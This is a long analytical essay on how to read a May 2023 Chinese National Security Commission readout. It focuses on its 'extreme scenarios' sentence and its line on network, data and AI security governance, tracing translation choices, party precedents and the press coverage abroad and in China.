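About a week after the Commission met, Xi said on a tour of an industrial park in Inner Mongolia that building up the domestic market was meant to ensure the "normal operation of the national economy under extreme circumstances". *The Wall Street Journal* treated this as the second of two similar warnings and, according to *China Economic Review*'s summary, said Xi had extended the idea of extreme scenarios to the economy.

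Goodrich's history suggests the opposite order. The Inner Mongolia remark closely follows what Xi had said about supply chains in a speech in April 2020 and again at a party plenum that October. In the April speech he wanted at least one alternative source for every important product, and he wanted the rest of the world to depend more on Chinese supply chains so that China could deter foreigners from cutting off its own supplies. These ideas went into the "new development pattern", the programme that the Commission promised in its headline to safeguard. Xi was thus repeating a three-year-old economic argument, and the two statements look more alike in English, where both contain the word "extreme", than in Chinese.

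The remark still helps explain the sentence, because it shows that at about the time of the meeting Xi was thinking about how to keep the economy working under extreme conditions. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission thought he was alluding to a break with the American economy. Goodrich also counts a long armed conflict among the "extreme situations" for which China is preparing. The same supplies would help in either case, and in a pandemic too.

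Outsiders cannot easily tell from China's preparations which event it fears. The US commission's 2024 report gives estimates of one to two years' supply for China's oil stockpile. Large reserves of food and fuel would help China survive an American blockade during a Taiwan crisis. But the report also notes that China had repeated famines in the twentieth century and energy shortages as recently as 2021, which are enough reason to build reserves.

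### A routine warning or a graver one

The sentence is hard to treat as an alarm about one approaching event, because Xi had given officials versions of it for almost a decade. Greitens finds that the emphasis on prevention in 2023 had been part of the doctrine since 2014. Observers had also disagreed in much the same way about an earlier warning. When Xi spoke of black swans and gray rhinos in January 2019, commentators at the time took him to mean risks to the domestic economy, while Goodrich argues that he was mainly concerned about dangers from abroad.

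The warnings were frequent but not necessarily empty, and their tone had become darker. At the 2017 congress Xi called China's prospects bright and its challenges severe, and said the country was still in an important "period of strategic opportunity". At the 2022 congress he said that opportunities and risks existed side by side and that uncertainty was rising. In March 2023 he accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". In May the Commission kept the language of the 2022 congress and added a stronger term. The call to prepare probably reflects a real increase in concern, most of which was already public before the meeting.

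Later use of the term counts against Jin's narrow definition. At an April 2026 Politburo study session on natural disasters, Xi told officials to establish both bottom-line thinking and extreme-scenario thinking so that they could respond better to "major and catastrophic disasters", according to CSIS's *At the 25th Collective Study Session of the CCP Politburo*, a translation of the Xinhua report. He also called for early warning, emergency plans, regional rescue centres and arrangements for moving people and rebuilding. If the term meant the danger of war in 2023, its meaning had clearly widened by 2026. More likely it was a general method from the start, since the 2023 readout addresses it to everyone working in national security.

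Meng's essay also applies extreme-scenario thinking broadly, to natural disasters, social conflict within China and pressure from foreign powers, including military stand-offs, trade wars and attempts to deny China key technology. The Chinese term for such foreign pressure, *jixian shiya* (极限施压), shares the word *jixian* with extreme-scenario thinking, and Chinese media have associated it with American policy since 2019. Another party commentator, writing on 7 June 2023, also named this pressure as a main reason for the new way of thinking. The United States therefore featured prominently in party writers' explanations of extreme-scenario thinking, though they did not limit the term to war.

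Meng's historical example also weakens the contrast between preparing for war and preventing it. In the 1960s China moved industry deep inland, a programme known as the Third Front, because its leaders feared attack by the United States or the Soviet Union. Meng credits the programme with "preventing war through preparation", since it made an invasion harder before China had a nuclear force that could strike back. It is hard to know whether the programme prevented a war. But a leadership that reasons this way can prepare seriously for a war it hopes to avoid, and foreign governments will find those preparations difficult to distinguish from plans to start one.

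The evidence best fits a broad instruction to plan for severe shocks, with confrontation with the United States as the most important case. A war over Taiwan was very probably one of the contingencies, but the wording does not single it out or indicate how likely the leadership thought it was.

### Whether the sentence covers AI

The argument that this call covers AI rests on the breadth of the party's security doctrine. In September 2021 the party newspaper People's Daily, in a passage that Kewalramani quotes, listed AI as a field of national security alongside finance, space, the polar regions and others. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also includes AI and data among the doctrine's 20 fields. Officials who worked on AI security in May 2023 therefore belonged to the "national security front" that the sentence addresses. Read literally, the sentence required them to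 apply both ways of thinking to their work.

For AI, bottom-line thinking would mean deciding which outcomes are unacceptable and building safeguards against them. An official might start with a leak of sensitive data or the mass spread of AI-generated rumours, both easy to foresee in 2023. Extreme-scenario thinking would mean assuming a much more serious failure had already happened, such as people losing control of a powerful system, and working out how to contain it. These examples only illustrate the method, and the meeting's line on AI contains neither term.

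The early commentary did not connect them either. Jin and Li did not mention AI when they talked about worst cases. The Global Times mentioned it only at the end of its article, where Shen Yi, a Fudan University professor who works on cybersecurity, said that China would embrace such technologies and make the best use of them for its economy, governance and national security. Meng's essay describes technology as something that rivals may withhold from China and as a source of growth that could ease social conflict, but not as a danger in itself. A complete loss of access to foreign chips would have fitted this commentary better as an extreme AI scenario than a loss of human control.

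The 2026 session on disasters shows that the leadership can tie the two ways of thinking to a particular danger. In CSIS's translation, Xi names catastrophic disasters in the same sentence as the two terms, then lists what officials should do about such disasters. The 2023 readout contains nothing similar about AI, so it is unclear whether anyone at the meeting was thinking of an AI catastrophe.

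## The AI line: its wording and its precedents

The worst-case sentence is little help in working out what the Commission wanted on AI, so the best evidence is the AI line itself, read alongside earlier texts with similar wording. The line, 提升网络数据人工智能安全治理水平, is seven words with no punctuation. Chinese nouns have no plural endings and can follow one another without "of" or "and", so a translator has to supply most of the connecting words that English needs.

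| Chinese | Pinyin | Basic meaning | Also translated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 提升 | *tisheng* | raise | improve, enhance |
| 网络 | *wangluo* | network, networks | internet, cyber |
| 数据 | *shuju* | data | |
| 人工智能 | *rengong zhineng* | artificial intelligence | |
| 安全 | *anquan* | security | safety |
| 治理 | *zhili* | governance | control, oversight |
| 水平 | *shuiping* | level | standard |

The first and last words belong together as "raise the level of". Translators disagree about the words in between.

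### Two fields or three

Xinhua's English version lists two fields, "internet data and artificial intelligence". On that reading, the task covered AI and data that travels over networks, but not the protection of the networks themselves. The line can also be read as listing three fields: networks, data and AI.

The grammar allows both readings. "Network data" (网络数据) is an established legal term, which China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016 defines as electronic data collected, stored, transmitted, processed or produced through networks. It also appears in a July 2023 book by the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. CSIS's translation of one chapter, *General Secretary Xi Jinping’s Introduction to Important Ideology Regarding China*, includes a passage on "network data management". So Xinhua's translators did not make an elementary mistake.

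Parallel party texts, however, support reading the line as naming three fields. The closest is the Politburo's announcement of 18 November 2021, when it approved the National Security Strategy for 2021–25. Xinhua's Chinese report of that meeting lists network security, data security and AI security (网络安全、数据安全、人工智能安全). Each field has its own *anquan*, and the Chinese list comma (、) separates them. The sentence also shares the verb *tisheng* and the noun *zhili* with the 2023 AI line, which looks like a shortened version of it.

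*Party pledges to safeguard key interests* (Xu, 2021), a report in the state-run China Daily, also listed three fields in English: "the security of the internet, data and artificial intelligence". Without the comma, the wording matches Xinhua's 2023 phrase. A lost comma may fully explain the 2023 wording, though the translators could also have had the legal term in mind.

If the drafters meant three fields in 2023, they may have left out the commas because they had already used commas to separate the five tasks, and more of them inside one task would have made the list hard to follow. The 2022 congress report similarly uses a single *anquan* for a series of fields, including networks and data.

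The substance of the regulator's book also suggests that the task covers more than data. In CSIS's translation, the most realistic and common threats to China come from cyberspace, and the chapter describes attacks on energy, finance, telecommunications and aviation. It would be odd for the Commission to set a digital security task that left out the computers running the power grid.

### "Security" or "safety"

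In English, "safety" usually suggests accidents and unintended harm, while "security" suggests enemies and deliberate attacks. "AI safety" is also the name of a field that studies, among other things, how people might lose control of very capable systems. To an English reader, "AI safety governance" therefore suggests testing models for dangerous abilities, while "AI security governance" suggests protecting the state.

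The ambiguity of *anquan* makes Chinese AI policy hard to interpret in general, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024). Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think-tank, explains that the word makes it hard to distinguish extreme risks from much broader concerns, such as attacks on AI models and the control of politically sensitive content. He writes "safety/security" where the context does not settle the meaning.

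"Security" is the better translation of *anquan* in the AI line. All five of the Commission's tasks contain the word, and in the other four it clearly means security, appearing once in "political security" and three times in "national security". The Commission is also a national security body. But this evidence supports the choice of English word more than it shows which dangers the line covers, since the party's idea of national security includes even contaminated food and factory accidents.

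Biosecurity is a useful comparison because the Politburo listed it alongside AI security in 2021. The Chinese term, 生物安全, covers both accidental laboratory leaks and biological weapons. The official English version of a 2024 party document, quoted by Sheehan, translates it as "biosafety and biosecurity". By the same logic, "AI security" can cover both systems that fail by accident and systems that someone attacks or misuses.

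Regulators had been using *anquan* more narrowly in practice. The internet regulator's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, issued before 2023, required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations", in Sheehan's translation. He writes that the evaluations were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed on citizens' economic and social rights.

Technical officials used *anquan* for another set of problems. *“十四五”国家重点研发计划“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2022年度项目申报指南*, a draft guide for applicants to a state research programme, already has "security governance" (安全治理) in its title. The programme covers cyberspace, and its first project deals with attackers who steal or tamper with machine-learning models. An official who read the AI line in May 2023 would probably have thought first of unwanted content, leaked data and attacks of this kind. *Anquan* could also cover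 a system escaping human control, but Chinese regulation did not usually use it that way.

### "Governance" or "control"

Some journalists used firmer words than "governance". AFP's headline had "tighter controls over AI". A report carried by RNA News used three phrases for the same two characters, 治理: "greater state control of AI" in the headline, "greater state oversight" in the opening sentence, and "security governance" in a later quotation.

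*Zhili* is broader than "control". Xi's report to the 2022 congress applies it to running the whole country, in the slogan about modernising China's "system and capacity for governance" (治理体系和治理能力). It can include laws, technical standards, research, public services and policing. The drafters did not use *jianguan* (监管, supervision or regulation) or *guankong* (管控, management and control), which are narrower words for what the headlines described.

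"Control" suggests that the Commission had decided on tighter restrictions. But officials can also raise the level of governance by writing clearer rules, training more inspectors or improving tests, none of which necessarily makes life harder for companies. The interpretation is still understandable, since governing the internet in China involves a great deal of control.

In the fuller sentence of 2021, the Politburo called for better governance in "fields" (领域) such as AI security. This also helps establish that officials were supposed to govern the security side of AI, so the AI line is a poor basis for claims about the party's approach to AI in general, including industrial subsidies or jobs.

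The existing work that officials were to improve included the rules on algorithms and deepfakes. In 2021 the Politburo wanted to "speed up raising" (加快提升) capability in these fields. The Commission left "speed up" out of its AI task but used it in the next one, on early warning. The drafters may have just wanted a shorter phrase, but the wording contains no sign that the Commission wanted AI work to go faster than the Politburo had wanted eighteen months earlier.

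### The Politburo's study session of 2018

The party leadership had discussed the risks of AI well before ChatGPT. On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held a study session on AI, one of its regular meetings where an expert lectures the members and Xi gives a speech. The lecturer was Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published the official account in English (*Translation*, 2018).

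Nearly all of the account is about development. Xi called AI a strategic technology and wanted China in the front ranks of AI theory, with the core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". In one sentence on risk, late in the account, he said officials should analyse and prevent AI's potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控).

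Translators have used both "safe" and "secure" in this phrase. DigiChina chose "secure" in 2018, while Beijing Review, a state magazine, used "safe, reliable and controllable" when Xi repeated the phrase in 2025. In an editor's note to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the 2025 speech, Graham Webster calls a suitable translation "challenging, rarely perfect", and dependent on context.

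"Controllable" is just as unclear, because it does not specify who should be in control or of what. Sheehan thinks that for years senior leaders used the phrase to mean national security and sovereign control over AI more than the technical safety of the systems. The 2018 speech gives this reading some support, since Xi was plainly worried about depending on foreign technology. A related party term, 自主可控, "independent and controllable", refers to freedom from such dependence.

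But the sentence on risk follows a passage on using AI in schools, hospitals, housing and policing, rather than appearing in the part of the speech about core technologies. The next sentence calls for research on "legal, ethical, and social issues", so "controllable" may well have included the behaviour of AI systems used on the public. Neither meaning is the same as preventing a very capable AI from escaping human control, and the published account contains nothing that specific.

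Gao later wrote about that danger in a 2021 paper he co-authored on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. According to Sheehan, the paper described a system that could keep improving itself until it far surpassed human abilities, with a "catastrophic" result unless people took sufficient countermeasures. There is no evidence that Gao told the Politburo about this danger in 2018.

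The idea also appeared in one official document in September 2021, when an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI that included a call to keep AI always under human control. Sheehan treats this as the first hint of concern about frontier AI risk in official policy, but he adds that the document was soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily represent the leadership's views.

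### AI security before ChatGPT

The Politburo's November 2021 announcement is the most important precedent for the AI line because it contains almost all the same words. Neican, a newsletter on Chinese politics, has a full English translation in *Politburo meeting* (2021). The announcement's sentence on AI security opens with the need to keep controlling COVID-19, then lists biosecurity, cyber security, data security and, last, AI security.

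That opening suggests that the AI line owes its wording partly to pandemic policy. In September 2021, during the pandemic, the Politburo held a study session on biosecurity, and the official headline included the phrase "raise national biosecurity governance capability" (提高国家生物安全治理能力). Two months later the leadership applied nearly the same formula to biosecurity and three digital fields together. Both uses came before public chatbots had caused alarm.

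AI was a minor part of the 2021 announcement. In the South China Morning Post, Shen described the technology side of the new strategy as a drive for self-sufficiency amid tension with Washington. That emphasis is supported by the published summary, which calls self-reliance in science and technology a "strategic support" for national security and development.

In April 2022, the Commission's office and the party's propaganda department published a study guide to the comprehensive national security concept. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025) is an English version of the guide's section on technology. Most of the section is about catching up with foreign rivals and breaking through "choke points" such as high-end chips, and it includes AI among the frontiers that China should target.

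Near the end, the guide discusses the harm technology can do. It describes many technologies as "double-edged swords" and calls for a monitoring and early-warning system for technological security. It says officials should concentrate on AI, gene editing, medical diagnostics, self-driving vehicles, drones and service robots, and should speed up legislation in these fields. The next sentence is about fairness and the balance between technology and employment, so the passage covers a wide range of problems.

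This passage combines AI, early warning and legislation, which the Commission listed as three separate tasks thirteen months later. This makes it more likely that the early-warning system adopted in 2023 was meant to cover AI, even though the document's title does not mention AI. The guide also classifies AI under technological security, while the Politburo had treated AI security as a separate field, so officials had evidently not agreed on how to classify it.

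The congress report of October 2022 supports the same conclusion. Its list of security systems to strengthen covers the economy, major infrastructure, finance, networks, data, biology, resources, nuclear security, space and the sea, but not AI. AI appears in the economic part of the report, among the new "growth engines". Like the Commission's task list, this one is open-ended, so the omission does not mean that the party had stopped regarding AI as a security matter, but it does suggest that AI ranked below the ten fields named.

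### April 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a month after the congress. Chinese companies hurried to build competitors, and on 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft *Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* for public comment. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound or other content.

The draft made providers responsible for what their systems produced. Content had to reflect "core socialist values" and could not encourage the overthrow of state power or the socialist system. It also had to be true and accurate, which was a demanding standard because chatbots regularly invent facts. Providers had to prevent discrimination, use lawful training data and protect users' personal information. When a system produced forbidden content, the provider had to retrain the model within three months to prevent a recurrence,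 as well as filter the content.

The draft also required a company to submit a security assessment (安全评估) to the regulator before offering a service to the public. The term contains the same *anquan* as the AI line, and its practical meaning here is fairly clear, because the draft deals with content, data and users' rights and has no provisions on an AI that evades human control or helps someone build a weapon. The draft is the nearest official example of AI "security governance" before the Commission met, although a regulator of online content would naturally start with content.

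On 28 April the Politburo discussed AI at a meeting on the economy. The published summary has three clauses on AI: attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), create an environment for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it literally means "general-purpose AI", and in the spring of 2023 people in China also used it for systems like ChatGPT. The remark is therefore weak evidence that the Politburo was thinking about AI with human-level abilities.

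The Politburo used the same verb, "attach importance to" (重视), for both development and risk. In DigiChina's collection, the researcher Kristy Loke describes the remark as a call to balance AI development with governance. But development comes first and takes up two of the three clauses, as one would expect from a meeting about growth.

The Commission's line, a month later, mentions only security. The leadership probably hadn't become less enthusiastic about AI in the meantime. Xi chaired both meetings, and the difference in emphasis matches their agendas, one economic and the other on security. Party members also received the two messages together. *2023年6月党员理论学习资料* (2023), a set of study materials from a Chinese educational institution, contains accounts of the Commission's meeting and of a Politburo meeting on the economy, almost certainly the April one.

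### What was new in May 2023

The Politburo had already said publicly in November 2021 that AI is a security matter and that officials should govern it better. Xi had warned about the risks of AI in 2018, and the Politburo repeated the warning only a month before the Commission met.

The new element in 2023 was AI's higher rank. In 2021 AI security was the fourth item in one clause of a long announcement, after passages on political subversion, finance, food, energy, social conflict and industrial accidents. In 2023 it was part of the second of only five tasks, and the Commission's list didn't name finance, food or energy. Biosecurity was also dropped, a few months after China abandoned its zero-COVID policy, so AI was now grouped only with other digital issues.

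The drafters most likely took an existing formula and gave it a higher place because of ChatGPT, released in November, and its Chinese competitors. The Commission may simply have been carrying out the National Security Strategy, which still had more than two years to run and whose announcement contained nearly the same words. That would better explain the wording, because nothing in the AI line is specific to generative AI. But ChatGPT and its competitors better explain why AI moved up the agenda, since the congress had left AI out of its security list just before ChatGPT appeared.

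The change looked modest to at least one specialist at the time. In an August 2023 essay, Greitens identified four areas in which Chinese security policy was evolving: the balance between security and development, counter-espionage, security education, and the use of foreign policy to protect the regime. AI was not among them, but she was writing about security policy as a whole, and the line on AI was a single short phrase with little to analyse.

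Later lists give AI security a more settled position. Legarda and Drinhausen (2025), in *China Security and Risk Tracker 01/2025*, published by the German think-tank MERICS, compare the types of security in China's 2025 white paper with earlier versions and count AI security and data security among four types added since 2022. The Politburo had used both terms in 2021, so the party was formalising existing categories. The Commission's task list is one step in that process, and the first known case of the Commission itself announcing AI security as a task. The Commission publishes so little about its meetings that it could have set similar tasks earlier without disclosing them.

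### Technology as a tool of security work

*Keji funeng*, or technology empowerment, appears twice in the readout, both times in reference to tools for the security agencies. *Funeng* is a business term that literally means "to give ability", and Neican translates the whole phrase as "technology's enabling power".

The first of the two mentions of technology empowerment in 2023 repeats the 2021 announcement, in which the Politburo asked for more attention to coordination, legal thinking, technology empowerment and the grassroots. The Commission listed the same four in the same order. The second mention has no counterpart in 2021. In it, the Commission wanted to "advance" (推进) technology empowerment as part of a change in how national security is protected, which is a stronger demand than paying more attention to it.

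Xi had already called for the use of AI in this kind of work. At the 2018 study session he asked for the "deep application of AI in the field of public security" and for AI systems to support government decisions. He also wanted AI used to raise the level of social governance, a party term that includes keeping order in local communities. The 2018 speech therefore also treated AI as a tool for governing people, while the AI line treats it only as something for officials to govern.

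The 2022 research guide puts both roles under one heading, "security governance". In the first project, researchers were to protect AI models trained across many computers against leaks, theft and tampering. They were to detect more than 98 percent of attacks while losing no more than 5 percent of the model's accuracy. The second project was about identifying people. Researchers were to develop ways to analyse groups and relationships online and to match virtual identities with real ones, with at least 85 percent accuracy in detecting identities from several kinds of data.

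The two aims also support each other. Police who use software to recognise faces or trace anonymous accounts need models that their targets cannot fool and data that nobody has altered. As the security agencies followed the instruction on technology empowerment, they would have more need of the protection that the AI line covers.

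## How the AI line was read abroad and in China

Within a day of the meeting, news agencies were running headlines about the AI line. Their reports quoted almost nobody on what it meant, so their interpretation shows mostly in what they put first and what they placed beside the line. Chinese media gave it much less attention. Reporters and specialists read the line in four broad ways: the leadership was worried about dangerous AI, wanted tighter political control of information and data, was continuing to widen its security agenda, or mainly saw AI as something to use.

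### How one task became a headline

Xinhua's English version had already made AI easier to notice by leaving out the tasks on law and education, which made AI one of three tasks instead of one of five. The other two, political security and early warning, were old party themes that meant little to most foreign readers, while AI was widely covered in the news six months after the release of ChatGPT.

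The Associated Press at first worked from that English text. The British newspaper *The Independent* put the agency's early report online at 06:23 London time on 31 May. The report opens with the party calling for stronger security measures and "highlighting the risks posed by advances in artificial intelligence". Xinhua's text calls for better security governance but does not describe any risk from AI, so the agency inferred that the party was highlighting such risks. Near the end, the report mentions a new warning from scientists and technology executives about the dangers of AI to humankind.

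The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published that warning on the same day as the meeting. In a single sentence, the signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers.

The agency rewrote its report at least twice, and the extinction warning moved up each time.

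| Version | First subject of the opening sentence | First mention of the extinction warning | Worst-case sentence | Beijing Youth Daily quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Associated Press | Security measures | Ninth sentence | No | No |
| Intermediate Associated Press | AI risks | Fifth sentence | No | Yes |
| Late Associated Press | AI risks | Third sentence | Yes | Yes |

The late version mentions the extinction warning before quoting the Commission. The agency also quotes the AI line first and the worst-case sentence shortly after, but in the readout the worst-case sentence comes two paragraphs before the AI line. The agency's order makes the call to be ready for "worst-case and extreme scenarios" sound like a conclusion about AI.

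Some of the agency's customers tied the meeting more closely to AI than the agency had. The Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023) is an edited copy of the late version, and its headline makes AI the reason for the security measures. The British broadcaster LBC's *Chinese leader urges national security drive over artificial intelligence risks* (2023) has nearly the same text as the early version, credited to the Press Association. According to the summary under its headline, Xi called a meeting of senior officials to tackle the threat from AI, although the meeting was about the whole security system.

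A report in the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder, almost certainly from AFP, opens with Xi and other officials calling for greater state oversight of AI "as part of work to counter 'dangerous storms' facing the country". That sentence joins two passages that are not connected in the readout.

Other outlets emphasized different parts of the same readout. CNN led with warnings of worst cases and stormy seas, and mentioned the AI line only in the second half of a sentence that also covered early warning and education. The Washington Times (2023) also led with worst-case scenarios, "amid growing tensions with the United States". Trivium China's *Feeling AInsecure* (2023), an issue of a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, put AI in its headline.

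CNN used a translation of the full Chinese text, in which AI is harder to mistake for the main subject. But access to the longer text doesn't fully explain the difference in coverage, because the Business Recorder report and the late Associated Press version also quote passages missing from Xinhua's English, and both lead with AI. Their editors evidently thought AI was the more newsworthy subject. That is a reasonable judgement, but it doesn't show how much time the Commission spent on AI.

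### The extinction statement

In later versions of its story, the Associated Press wrote that Beijing's statement "followed" the warning from San Francisco. The word may refer only to the order of the two announcements, but readers could take it to mean that the warning had prompted the statement.

The Center for AI Safety's statement is very unlikely to have influenced the Commission, which met on the afternoon of 30 May. San Francisco is 15 hours behind Beijing in summer, so if the Center released the statement on 30 May San Francisco time, it was already at least 3 p.m. in Beijing. The Commission's officials must have prepared the agenda and documents well before then. A March open letter, in which more than 1,000 researchers and technologists asked for a six-month pause in AI development, did come early enough to influence the drafters, but the readout contains nothing that resembles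 it.

Yao (2023), in *China, the West's AI Adversary, Joins Call for AI Oversight*, went furthest in combining the two events. Her article for the trade publication AI Business begins with the statement, and according to the line under the headline, China had this time joined the AI leaders who signed it. Yao is more careful in the body of the article and nearly contradicts that line, writing that Xi's instructions were ostensibly for China's "own sovereign security, rather than global safety".

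The statement's signatories included high-level figures from China's AI community, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). One was Zeng Yi, a government adviser, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter published by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. The Associated Press was therefore too narrow when it described the warning as coming from people "in the U.S." The Chinese signatories were speaking for themselves, though, so their signatures are evidence of Chinese scientists' views rather than the Commission's.

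### The Beijing Youth Daily quotation

The best evidence in the news reports for a leadership worried about dangerous AI is the quotation from Beijing Youth Daily, an official newspaper. The Associated Press introduced it with the words "the most recent party meeting reinforced the need to". What follows is very close to Xi's sentence on risk at the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI:

| Xi at the 2018 study session | Beijing Youth Daily, as quoted in 2023 |
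|---|---|
| Analyse and prevent AI's potential risks | "assess the potential risks, take precautions" |
| Protect the people's interests and national security | "safeguard the people's interests and national security" |
| Ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable | "ensure the safety, reliability and ability to control AI" |

The newspaper's wording has the same parts in the same order as the 2018 wording, and the two differ no more than two translations of one Chinese sentence would. The newspaper was almost certainly repeating the earlier text. Party papers often explain a new instruction by quoting an older one from the same leader. The word "reinforced" fits that practice, since a meeting can only reinforce a need that somebody has already stated.

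The quotation does not show how the newspaper introduced the sentence. The newspaper may have credited Xi's earlier speech, with the attribution lost in translation, or it may have mistakenly attributed the old words to the new meeting. Either way, the sentence adds nothing to what is known about the Commission's 2023 discussion. A few paragraphs later, the Associated Press reporters write that China had "warned as far back as 2018" about the need to regulate AI. The sentence they had already quoted was probably that warning, though they seem not to have noticed.

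Immediately after quoting the words about the "ability to control AI", the agency wrote that worries had grown about AI systems "outsmarting humans and slipping out of control", so a reader would naturally assume the newspaper meant the same danger. But Xi's published remarks in 2018 contained nothing about machines outsmarting people.

The quotation is still some evidence of how the line was understood in China. A Beijing newspaper apparently connected the new task with Xi's instruction on AI risk from five years earlier. That makes it a little more likely that officials did the same, and that they took the AI line to cover the technology's risks as well as data protection.

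### What Chinese media emphasised

Chinese news outlets mostly followed Xinhua's headline about modernising the security system and safeguarding the new development pattern. China Youth Daily (2023) carried the readout on its front page on 31 May. Caixin's short report covered the complexity of the security situation and the need for confidence, but did not mention AI. Newsgd, an English-language site, used "key national security tasks" in its headline but mentioned AI only near the end, between early warning and education.

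The Global Times, which had more room for interpretation, combined Xinhua's report that night with comments from Li Wei, the security expert at CICIR, and other observers. Besides Taiwan and the South China Sea, Li discussed diplomacy, praising China's part in reconciling Saudi Arabia and Iran as an example of shaping a favourable external environment. He also contrasted American sanctions on "key core technologies" with China's willingness to keep trading. The newspaper repeated the AI line without comment, though its observers did discuss early warning.

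The Global Times returned to technology in its second article, on 4 June, which is best known for Jin Canrong's remark about the danger of war. Experts told the paper that threats to China now extended from geopolitics to finance and "high-tech sectors", and that the main threat was a "new cold war" started by the United States. Their concern about technology was that a rival could withhold it or use it against China.

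State media had little freedom to choose their own angle on a meeting of this rank, so their silence on AI partly reflects the readout's emphasis. But the silence also shows that the party made no effort to publicise the AI line. If the leadership had wanted to warn the country about AI, it could easily have arranged expert comments, as it evidently could on security education.

### Concern about dangerous AI

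No journalist said outright that the Commission feared human extinction. The Associated Press summed up Beijing's worries as the "possible social and political harms" of new technology. Later in the same report, it said AI's risks came mainly from its ability to control autonomous weapons, financial tools and the computers that run power grids, hospitals and transport, without naming anyone who held that view.

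The AI line fits some of these dangers better than others. Because it puts AI next to networks and data, it could easily cover an attack on the software that runs a power grid, and could also cover an AI system that fails in such a setting. It less clearly covers a system that escapes human control. *Anquan* is broad enough to include that case, but regulators were not using the word that way in 2023. They already had an algorithm registry and security reviews, which they might have extended to frontier AI risk, but they had built both mainly to govern online content.

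Sheehan offers a way to test this reading. He interprets a brief call for AI safety oversight in a July 2024 party document by looking at the passages around it. These cover disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, so he concludes that the party had large-scale threats to public safety in mind. The same method gives a different result for the 2023 readout, which puts AI in the same task as networks and data, after political security and before a general early-warning system. Nothing immediately around it is about disasters or accidents.

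Sheehan's history of Chinese thinking on AI safety omits the Commission's meeting. It goes from the arrival of ChatGPT to the debates among Chinese scientists in the first half of 2023, and then to Xi's international proposals that October. Limited space may explain the omission. But Sheehan was looking for official signs of concern about extreme risks, and he included even the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, which were far less authoritative than a statement from a body chaired by Xi. Most likely, he did not regard the AI line as a statement about extreme risks, if he considered it at all.

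The case for this reading depends more on events around the time of the meeting. Sheehan describes rapid growth in Chinese discussion of AI safety during those months. In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a prominent research institute, held a full day of talks on frontier AI safety with Chinese and Western scientists. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, began speaking about the subject more often and more urgently. Several leading Chinese experts also applied bottom-line thinking to AI risk that year, which the early commentary on the Commission's meeting had not done.

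Such people matter because, as Sheehan notes, senior academics in China often have more say in policy than their American counterparts. Some of their concern had plausibly reached the officials who drafted the task list, but there is no public record of it. A drafter who had absorbed their warnings could also have chosen much clearer words, as the science ministry's committee did in 2021 when it wrote that AI must always remain under human control.

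The later Associated Press report ends with an argument against taking any Chinese concern at face value. It quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, two scholars of technology and national security, who accuse China of a "blithe attitude toward technological risk" and of mismanaging crises. If they are right, an official phrase about AI security would count for little until officials acted on it. But their criticism of China's general record doesn't show what the phrase meant, because a government can be careless about a danger in practice and still sincerely want better rules for it.

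### Tighter political control

A second reading is that the AI line is about keeping information and data under party control. Most of the evidence for this comes from a report in Business Recorder, which mentions the raids on consulting firms that spring, the tougher counter-espionage law and the political content rules in the April draft on generative AI. Business Recorder also quotes Beijing's view that deepfakes (realistic fake images and audio made with AI) are a danger to "national security and social stability".

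The report exaggerates the scope of the draft by describing it as a law for "all AI products", but its general argument still holds. The people who had been writing China's AI rules cared most about content, and they were the obvious people to carry out the new task.

Specialists who studied the wider Chinese debate came to similar conclusions. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS and Rogier Creemers of Leiden University comment on four translated texts by officials, a state research institute and academics. Arcesati finds that the security of online information and networks was a top concern, and describes detailed technical standards meant to stop chatbots from giving politically undesirable answers. Creemers writes that Beijing's first priority for AI is managing risk, particularly where "threats to regime integrity" are involved. Neither discusses the Commission's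 meeting, but the attitudes they describe are probably close to those of the officials who had to interpret its task.

In one of the texts, two Chinese academics, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, feared that Western countries would use ChatGPT and similar tools to manipulate Chinese public opinion. They thought the tools' need for large amounts of data could expose government information and people's private details. They also feared military uses, easier crime, mass unemployment, and a world divided into AI "haves and have-nots" under American dominance. Political control would help against foreign manipulation and perhaps data exposure, but it would do little about unemployment or a shortage of advanced chips.

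Xinhua's English version puts political security and AI together in their own sentence, but that is weak support for this reading because the Chinese text lists them as two of five parallel tasks. The choice of nouns in the AI task is more useful evidence. The task does not mention information, in the sense of what people read and say. The drafters could have used "cultural security" or "information security", both of which had been on Xi's list of security fields since 2014, but they chose networks, data and AI, which cover systems as well as content.

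The political reading is right about much of the task, but probably not all of it. The party ranks its own rule first among security interests, so it would hardly leave AI-generated criticism out of "AI security". But the same officials also had to protect power grids from hackers and personal data from thieves, which they would have to do even under a government with no interest in censorship.

### A longer security agenda

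Greitens reads the meeting as mostly a continuation of earlier policy. She lists data and AI governance among the subjects it emphasised, along with early warning and public education, and says that many of these themes "had appeared earlier". She describes the third-term leadership as applying Xi's security doctrine and sees no sign that it wanted to debate or revise it.

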